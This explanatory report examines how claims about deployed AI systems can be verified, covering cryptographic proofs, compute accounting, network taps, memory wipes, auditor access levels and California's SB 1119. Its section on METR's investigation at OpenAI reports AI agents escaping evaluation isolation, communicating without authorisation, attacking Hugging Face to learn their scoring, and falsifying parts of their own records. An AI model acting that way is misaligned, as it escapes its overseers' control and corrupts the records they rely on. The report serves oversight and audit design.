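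Song points out that to rerun a model, an auditor needs its weights, the full text it received, including hidden instructions, and the seed (the starting number for its random choices). An ordinary API customer has only their own messages. For a talking toy, a log of that text would contain children's conversations, and a toymaker that truthfully claims to keep no recordings would have no log to hand over. The auditor could instead have adults talk to the toy, with the provider logging only those conversations. But the provider would then know which answers will be checked and could get only those right.

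### Certified models that failed on new data

A proof can tie every answer to an audited model, but the audit may not show how well that model performs on other data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examined schemes in which a company commits to a secret model and proves that it is accurate or fair on test data. The researchers built a model that passed such an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data from the same source.

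The researchers knew the test data in advance and designed the training data around it. They didn't break the cryptography or swap the model after the audit. A provider could, for example, train its model on the audit questions with correct answers and on similar questions with wrong ones. Every proof about that model would be valid. The researchers also succeeded against audits of fairness and of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data. Statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data didn't detect the forgery.

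Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six had no protection against forged training data. The other three gave too little detail for a firm verdict but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable.

The schemes had assumed that good results on the audit data would carry over to new data. That holds only if the model doesn't depend on the audit data, and many of the schemes let the company see the data before committing to a model. The proposed repair reverses the order:

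1. The company commits to its model and training data.
2. The auditor draws new test data that had no influence on either.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on the new data.
4. For each later answer, the company proves that the same committed model produced it.

The researchers proved that a model that passes this kind of audit will also have the certified property, within a small margin of error, on new data from the same source. The company sees the audit questions while it prepares its proof, so auditors can't safely reuse them and need new test data for each audit. Auditors who run the test inside a TEE can keep their questions secret and reuse them.

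### What a proof leaves out

Even the repaired procedure can't show that the auditor's test conversations resemble what children say. A proof also doesn't check whether the model's inputs are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Song likewise excludes the truth of information from outside tools. The first version of *FlashProve-Next* doesn't cover separate models that filter the output, so a toymaker with such a filter would need a second commitment and a second set of proofs.

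A proof also cannot show who is using the toy. If the toy's software sends "adult present: yes" with every question because a parent ticked a box during set-up, the company can prove only that its model received those words.

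## Accounting for all the computers a model could run on

A toymaker could attach a valid proof to every answer it shows an auditor and still run a second copy of the model, without the child filter, on a computer the auditor doesn't know about. A proof covers one answer, an attestation report covers one machine, and a test conversation covers only the server that answers it.

Negative claims such as "no unfiltered version exists" are the hardest to verify because supporting one requires accounting for every place a counterexample could be.

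Nobody can account for every copy of a model. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. But that copy can't serve many people until somebody runs it on suitable chips, and thousands of AI chips are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes compute accounting, in which a verifier checks that a company's declared work adds up to nearly all the work its chips did. If it does, the chips had little time for undeclared work.

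### Matching receipts to chips

The method has four steps:

1. List the hardware. The company declares every AI chip it owns or rents, and inspectors count them.
2. Collect a receipt for each job, showing which model ran, on which chips and for how long, in a form the verifier can check.
3. Compare the receipts with capacity. In one day, 1,000 chips can provide at most 1,000 chip-days.
4. Investigate whatever the receipts don't cover.

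Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and its receipts for one day cover 940 chip-days. An investigation might explain most of the remaining 60 chip-days as follows.

| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,000 |
| Covered by receipts | 940 |
| Switched off for repairs, according to power meters | 35 |
| Idle, according to power meters | 15 |
| Unexplained | 10 |

Whether a gap matters depends on how much computation it could hide. The treaty proposals focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Even if secret work used all 60 chip-days every day, it would take more than eight years to match 2,000 chips running for 90 days.

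A toy needs far less computing capacity. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, one GPU produced 202 tokens per second from an eight-billion-weight model. At that speed, an unfiltered copy could hold 50,000 conversations a day, each with twenty 50-token replies, on about three chips. A data centre that had accounted for 99% of its capacity could therefore run three such toys on the ten unexplained chip-days.

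The receipts can also overstate how much chip time a job needed. Chips rarely run at full speed, and the fraction of their maximum that they achieve varies from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A verifier can estimate the chip-days that a job should have taken as

W / (P × u),

where W is the number of operations in the declared job, P is the most operations a chip can do in a day, and u is the fraction of that maximum that a well-run chip achieves. Suppose the company's 940 chip-days assume that u is 40%. If its engineers had secretly reached 50%, the same work would have taken only 752 chip-days, leaving 188 for something else. That is three times the gap visible in the receipts. But if the company really did run at 40%, a verifier who assumed 50% would wrongly suspect it of hiding 188 chip-days.

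One way to narrow this uncertainty is to compare each job's power use over time with the pattern expected for that kind of work. Another is to give the chips a known task. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N.

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra chips can't speed up a chain. A short proof lets the verifier check the final result without repeating the work. Running many chains at once keeps the whole GPU busy. In principle, a company could use this to account for idle time, but it would have to pay for the electricity used on computation that has no other use.

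### Where the receipts would come from

In one version, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the AI chips sign certificates that identify the code, data and model behind each result. A dishonest operator could leave out the certificates for secret jobs, so the chips must also refuse to start with any system software that allows this. The ordinary remote attestation that cloud customers use isn't enough, because it doesn't require a company to report every job.

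*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips and sealing them together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and sign statements about it. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. Many devices could combine their records into one statement, such as that no model above a certain size has ever been trained on any of them, without revealing the details of each job.

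Network taps avoid the need to modify the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for every link between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The tap computes digests of all the data passing through and sends only the digests to the verifier. The company keeps the data.
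2. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the company can check that the tap leaks nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some digests, and the company puts the matching requests and answers into a sealed audit facility.
4. The facility reruns the model and checks that the results produce the same digests.

The tap also overwrites unused fields in each packet, where a company could hide messages. It fills them with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them. After enough successful checks, the verifier can conclude that the chips had little time for other work. The design doesn't directly stop a company from running a secret job, but it makes the results hard to get out.

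| Source of receipts | What it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from AI chips | Chips that can't skip a certificate, even if their owner tampers with them | A limited open-source version exists, but chips probably aren't secure enough |
| Guarantee processors | Sealed enclosures, open designs and a monitored supply chain | A proposal with several unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | A tap on every link, stored data, guards and an audit facility | A detailed design; a demonstration device might take a small team a few months |
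| Power meters and other sensors | Inspections for tampering and hidden cables, and good estimates of chip efficiency | Meters exist, but the estimates are still rough |

Ordinary network taps are already common. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt, according to Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper's aim is a system that rival governments could add to existing data centres. The difficult part is building taps that work when the data centre's owner and the verifier each suspect the other of cheating.

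Experts differ on how soon useful accounting could begin, partly because they want to verify different things. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and how much of it goes to training, as verifiable now or soon. Cankaya thinks such totals reveal too little about whether a company is following the rules, and wants evidence that identifies every job. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, rules on data centres could be verified within a few years. That would require special-purpose hardware and a data centre that all sides had checked.

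None of these receipts covers a data centre that the company left off its list. Cankaya and colleagues exclude this problem from their design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracing chips from the factory, studying satellite images, and talking to the builders, suppliers and finance staff who would know about a hidden site. These methods suit a search for thousands of chips, but a toymaker can rent three from a cloud company with a credit card. To detect that, an inspector would have to find the bill.

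### Three ordinary claims

The claim "This toy never reaches another server" is the easiest of the three to check, because one toy has few ways to connect. A school could put its toys on a separate network that allows connections only to the toymaker's declared server, and log every attempt to contact any other. If the toys have no mobile radio and can't connect to a nearby phone, all their traffic goes through this network. But the school can't see where the declared server sends data, so the toymaker would need taps on that server's connections to show that it doesn't forward the children's voices.

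The claim that "no version without the child filter exists" is probably false as worded. If the filter is a separate program, the unfiltered model existed before anyone added it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download an unfiltered copy. The company could more plausibly claim that its own copy runs only behind the filter. The devices that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce this restriction by encrypting the weights so that only approved devices with the required safeguards can decrypt them. A copy of the encrypted weights would be useless on other devices. The encryption would have to begin during training, because it can't protect unencrypted copies saved earlier.

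A verifier could check the claim "we retain no data" by having a machine overwrite its memory and prove that it did. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a prototype that the engineering firm Amodo Design built in 2026. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough random-looking data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In that time, the processor in the test could compute about 40,900 digests, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly must therefore have stored the values, which leaves no room for other data.

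The prototype wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached drive. From tests on NVIDIA's H200 chips, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of a larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the wipe included its disks. All the machines must be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move the data between them.

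The firm expects less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) to remain unwiped, mostly because the machine needs some software to run the test. That space is too small for most language models but could hold nearly 20,000 hours of transcribed speech. A wipe is therefore better evidence that a machine holds no hidden model than that it holds no transcripts of children's speech. A wipe also can't show whether someone copied the transcripts to another machine beforehand.

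### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

The most expensive option is to replace chips that aren't secure enough to sign receipts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Partly for this reason, Cankaya favours adding taps to existing data centres, and expects companies and governments to accept them only if they cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. Random sampling helps keep the cost down because the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the data centre. A clean sample of 3,000 receipts provides as much assurance about 100,000 chips as it does about 1,000.

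Companies also worry that inspectors will steal their weights or their customers' data. With network taps, the verifier receives only digests, but the audit facility has to handle the originals. Cankaya proposes putting three small computer clusters inside the facility, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing a result only if all three outputs match. A dishonest verifier could still make its cluster produce a different output on purpose, which would leak one bit each time. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how many mismatches to tolerate.

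Customers' privacy is harder to reconcile with this method, because an auditor can't rerun conversations that the company hasn't kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping data for only a few days, storing a small random sample, or letting customers keep their own records. The maker of a talking toy could weaken its promise to "we delete recordings after three days", which would leave auditors some conversations to rerun.

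False alarms may be the most serious problem. If an audit reruns 3,000 answers a day and one in 10,000 honest answers fails because of a hardware fault or software error, the verifier will get about two false alarms a week. If the verifier treats each one as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it routinely dismisses them, a company can pass off real cheating as a malfunction. The usual proposal is to investigate in stages, first asking for an explanation, then moving on to closer inspections, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree on these stages beforehand, but does not say what the stages should be.

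### When a contract has to be enough

Accounting for every computer is proportionate when a violation could do enormous harm and would need thousands of chips, as with a secret training run that breaks a treaty. A company with 1,000 chips at $30,000 each has $30 million of hardware, so a verification budget of 1% to 10% of that would be $300,000 to $3 million. An unfiltered AI toy could run on three chips, and 1% of their price is $900, which is too little to pay for much of an inspection.

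A school or shop that buys such a toy will usually have to rely on a contract with penalties. As with sampled checks of a model's answers, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose secretly keeping children's recordings is worth $200,000 to a toymaker, and there is a 5% chance that a leak or a former employee will reveal it. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million, which could bankrupt a small toymaker before it paid in full. If the contract also lets the buyer inspect the servers and cloud bills without notice, and this raises the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty just above $400,000 is enough. The buyer could ask the toymaker to deposit that amount with a third party, so the money is available if an inspector finds the recordings.

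## Auditors working inside the company

A customer's contractual right to inspect a company's servers is only useful if the customer can send someone who knows where to look. Auditors who work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement can read its settings, logs and internal messages, and question its staff. They can then publish their conclusion without revealing the confidential evidence behind it, as financial auditors do.

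### What outsiders can't see

Brundage and colleagues list many kinds of non-public evidence that a company could show an auditor. These are the most useful for checking deployment claims:

- versions of the model with the safeguards switched off, which show how much the product depends on its filters
- logs and configuration records, which show what settings each customer had and when they changed
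- reports of past incidents, including faults that the company fixed before any customer noticed
- records of decisions, such as who approved a launch and over what objections
- staff, who can explain where the company's practice differs from its written policy

An auditor checking a toymaker's promise to delete recordings, for example, could look at the storage settings and ask the engineer in charge of backups how long they are kept. The company may also have indirect evidence about parental supervision, such as how many parents have ever opened a transcript.

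An auditor can also examine one part of a company carefully and draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The examples show how each might arise at a toymaker.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Auditing only the best-behaved system | The flagship bear passes, but a cheaper bear uses an older filter |
| Auditing settings that later change | An engineer loosens the filter a week after the audit |
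| Checking parts but not the whole | The model and its web search are each safe, but together they read out an unsuitable page |
| Checking the wrong boundary | Strangers can't get into the app, but anyone in the office can copy the recordings |

### How much access an auditor needs

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI models had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why such access is too little.

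A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer and use them to guide the search. They can also check whether safety training has hidden a dangerous ability by training the model further on a few harmful examples, which can be enough to undo most of the safety training.

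Black-box access also prevents an auditor from testing the model and its filters separately, which matters if the maker later changes a filter.

Casper and colleagues add another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. This access is more useful than access to the weights for checking most deployment claims.

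Companies have argued for less access. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's position is reasonable for some questions. A conversation with a toy is enough to show that it tells children where to find matches, but it can't verify a claim about what happens to the recording of that conversation.

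The companies' stronger argument is the risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell, who favour deeper access, accept that remote evaluation could expose a model to theft or manipulation, including by governments. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. They also note that privacy law and export controls restrict what some auditors may see, and that an auditor who works for several competitors could carry information between them.

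Several compromises reduce these risks:

- "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run any analysis on the model without copying its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, it allows every testing technique that full white-box access does.
- A "clean team" of auditors sees the secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest.
- Auditors work on the company's premises or on computers that it monitors.
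- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so none of them sees everything.
- Contracts make auditors liable for leaks.

Secure hardware can also let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. The risk of theft justifies not giving auditors a copy of the weights, but with these options available, it is a poor reason to refuse them supervised access. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not yet feasible. Sixteen months later, outside researchers were working on OpenAI's premises, but only for a few days at a time.

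### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels don't measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
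| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Private test questions, limited attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, incident records | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive attacks, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
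| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware for tampering | Possibly late 2027 |

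In giving dates for the two highest levels, Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They also gave very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4.

| Level | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in policies or safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
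| AAL-2 | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties, and tampered chips |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and copies without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

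An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. If a toymaker says in writing that it keeps no recordings, the auditor might check this against its policy and look for obvious contradictions. This can catch an honest mistake, but a company willing to lie to its customers can also lie to the auditor.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, but assumes that the parts they sample are typical. Suppose a company runs 40 versions of a model, one of which has no child filter. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 25% chance of finding that version, but no chance if the company picks the ten and wants to hide it.

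An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything and would catch most attempts to hide a problem. But Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception. To verify the claim about recordings at that level, auditors would have to search for servers the toymaker hadn't declared, as well as inspect those it had.

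Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They designed the levels for those companies, and a toymaker has far less to audit. Still, if a company sells 100,000 toys, a $300,000 audit would add $3 to the cost of each, which is probably affordable for a large brand but not for a small one.

### Progress since the forecast

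Two reviews at roughly the lowest level had already happened when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and outside reviewers had examined OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and the best-documented outside work of 2026 still does not reach that level. Google's double-blind pilot in August let outsiders test a closed model with secret questions, but they didn't examine the company's practices. METR's investigation at OpenAI the same month included interviews and confidential records, but it lasted six days rather than months and excluded the company's safeguards.

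Companies may also lack some of the documents that an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to check, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so OpenAI probably did not yet have a complete one covering its training to give an auditor.

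### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigation began with a claim of isolation that turned out to be false. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be cut off from one another and from outside systems, but they communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report details the terms of the investigation, which is rare because companies usually negotiate such contracts privately, and some don't name their evaluators.

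| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Payment | OpenAI paid no fee but gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Dates under investigation | OpenAI set them as 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | The two sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI had requested |
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

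The researchers had much more access than a customer would. They read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed to help analyse the records. But they couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's computers or send questions to the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had withdrawn this model from its own researchers too.

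With this evidence, METR established that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the unauthorised communication and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. No outsider could have learned this from the public product.

The return visits improved the findings considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, from a much broader search. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated from the results that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Auditors can use this cross-check whenever two sets of records should agree, although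 here both sets came from OpenAI.

Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers couldn't read everything themselves. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the investigated agents had used. METR warns that the agents helping with the review made errors that it didn't notice for some time, and that others probably remain. Some of the investigated agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. METR found this in about 7% of the records and judged every case it found to be a minor experiment.

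METR agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread, or whether the planned repairs would be effective. It also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it hadn't seen before publication. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did over about a week in July, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's training systems are isolated now.

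### Who can check that training runs offline

OpenAI has since made the stronger claim that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Campbell (2026) reported the change on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a detailed account of the November document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. After someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

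The claim covers a model's training but not the whole period before its release. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to use by its staff, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

An outsider can test a toy by recording its traffic, but cannot record what leaves OpenAI's training computers. An auditor inside the company could check each part of the claim separately.

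| Part of the claim | What an inside auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Training computers can't reach the internet | Examine the network settings and record traffic at the boundary for several months |
| This applies to every frontier training run | Compare the list of runs with records of what the chips were doing |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Order halts without warning and time them |

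The third part is the easiest to test. If 20 surprise halts all met the limit, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of halts would miss it. The second part is the hardest, because one undeclared run would make the claim false. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept OpenAI's list of runs, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would use continuous monitoring and records of computing power to look for unlisted runs.

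For now, the checks 日本時事新聞 describes are OpenAI's own. OpenAI uses its strongest models to test the isolation and monitors all of its frontier models. An internal safety group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine only the most capable models, and only before public release. Testing a finished model can't show whether it was trained offline.

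OpenAI's own disclosures provide some evidence that its monitoring works. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added further barriers. Publishing an embarrassing failure makes OpenAI's account more believable, but doesn't reveal how many failures the monitoring missed. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but if staff disagree, the internal safety group decides.

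A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on METR and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Either arrangement would help most if it covered the repairs, because an outsider could then check the November claim.

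### Paying and choosing the auditor

METR refuses payment, which removes one reason to please a company, but it still has a reason to please companies because it needs their invitation. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and says this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

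An auditor who charges fees has a more familiar problem. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose several safeguards:

- The fee doesn't depend on the result.
- Lead auditors own no shares in the company.
- Staff wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.
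- Auditors disclose financial ties and don't sell consulting to the companies they audit.
- Contracts follow standard terms, so a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Other industries often treat a client as too important if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. At $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, an auditor would need at least $10 million in total annual fees to stay within the 10% limit. There may be too few leading AI companies to provide that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

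Even with these safeguards, the company can hire a different auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. A buyer or a charity can already pay for tests of consumer products, as the Mozilla Foundation did when it commissioned security tests of ten connected toys.

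Auditors also need someone to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They would also let auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise a company could hide a problem by keeping it outside the agreed scope.

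Staff at METR, AVERI and other organisations that evaluate AI systems helped write the proposal, so it comes partly from people with an interest in the business. It names METR's review of Anthropic as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Their interest is a reason to want people outside the industry to help set the standards, though it doesn't make the argument for more auditing wrong.

### Findings that expire

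Even an honest audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model, filters or standing instructions. Suppose a service has a probability p of an important change each week. The chance that an audit still describes it after t weeks is

(1 − p)ᵗ.

If p is 5%, this falls to 51% after 13 weeks and 26% after 26 weeks. An annual audit of such a service would usually be out of date long before the next audit.

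OpenAI has committed to checking at least every six months whether it needs to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. This fits Facchini's advice to repeat an audit when the model changes. But OpenAI decides when a change is large enough to require a revision, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* only sometimes covers models used solely inside the company.

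Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine new models and serious incidents as they arise. Software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and an important change would automatically lower its status until the auditor had reviewed the change.

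Deciding which changes are important enough to suspend the certificate is difficult. If every small update suspended it, customers would soon ignore the warnings, but a loose rule could let a company weaken a filter in several small steps. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed threshold yet.

A toymaker could use a fairly strict rule because its product doesn't need daily changes. The certificate could name the model version, the standing instructions, the filter and the storage settings, and lapse if any of them changed. To stop the toymaker from making many small unreviewed changes, the auditor could repeat a fixed set of secret tests after each change and compare the results with the original audit's rather than the previous version's. Parents could check the certificate's status in the toy's app, provided the auditor controlled what it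 displayed.

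## Laws, investigations and retailers that can demand evidence

A regulator can demand documents, logs and sworn answers from an unwilling company, and can seek penalties if the company refuses or lies. An outside auditor needs the company's consent. A toymaker can avoid an audit by not hiring an auditor, and METR's investigators had access to OpenAI's offices because OpenAI invited them. They examined only the subjects the two sides had agreed on.

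Laws can also create evidence by requiring companies to document their tests and keep the records. Without such a requirement, a company might never write down how it tested a filter, and would then have no record of the tests to show an auditor.

The risk of a large fine also makes an unchecked claim more believable, because it gives the company a reason to make sure the claim is true. Eufy's distributors paid less than $4.50 per device to settle the case over their cameras, which is unlikely to have worried other companies much. California's new law on children and chatbots allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

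### Whom Adam's Law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119 (also known as Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US law requires operators of companion chatbots both to assess the risks to children and to undergo independent child-safety audits.

The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a product can do rather than how the company sells it. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. A talking toy that acts as a child's friend and remembers earlier conversations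 seems to fit the definition, though its maker might argue that it is a voice assistant.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. For a talking toy, that is probably the toymaker, even if it rents the model from another company. Most of the duties apply only to operators that allow users under 18.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that determines age starts with a signal from the user's phone or computer. The operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account, and passes on an age bracket. If the signal isn't enough to determine the user's age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's social-media law. Eichen and Leong report that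 the proposed rules under that law would accept facial age estimates and government ID, but not a user's own statement.

The signal describes an account, so if a toy connects through an app on a parent's phone, its maker might receive the signal for an adult while a four-year-old is speaking. Giving every user the child protections would be safer for a toy and easier to check, because a tester could sign up as an adult and see whether the limits still applied.

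Under those limits, the chatbot by default can't use a child's earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications, and the child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An outside tester with a child's account can check whether the chatbot stops after an hour. But the law doesn't require an adult to be present, so an operator could comply even if a child spent two hours alone with the chatbot every day.

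### Risk assessments and records

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children must write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. For each risk, the operator must summarise any test results and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice.

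The law sets no minimum number of tests, however, and doesn't require the operator to report how many it ran and how many failed. An operator could summarise just 20 clean conversations, far too few to reveal a rare fault. The public may not see the assessment either. The operator only has to publish a child safety policy, with a "high-level description" of its safeguards, age checks and limits on using children's data.

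An operator must keep any record of the relevant conversations for at least three years if it notifies a parent about an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with their conversations. An investigator could then read what the chatbot wrote instead of relying on the company's account. A toymaker that promises parents it deletes every conversation would have to add an exception for these records.

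### What the child-safety audits examine

Summaries of the bill can be misleading. GovBuddy's summary describes annual risk assessments and an annual public report by the attorney general, but the enacted text on the same page contains neither.

The text requires a first audit by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later. A chatbot launched in mid-2027 could therefore run for about 18 months without an audit, while one launched in 2030 would need one before release. After the first audit, operators need another every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

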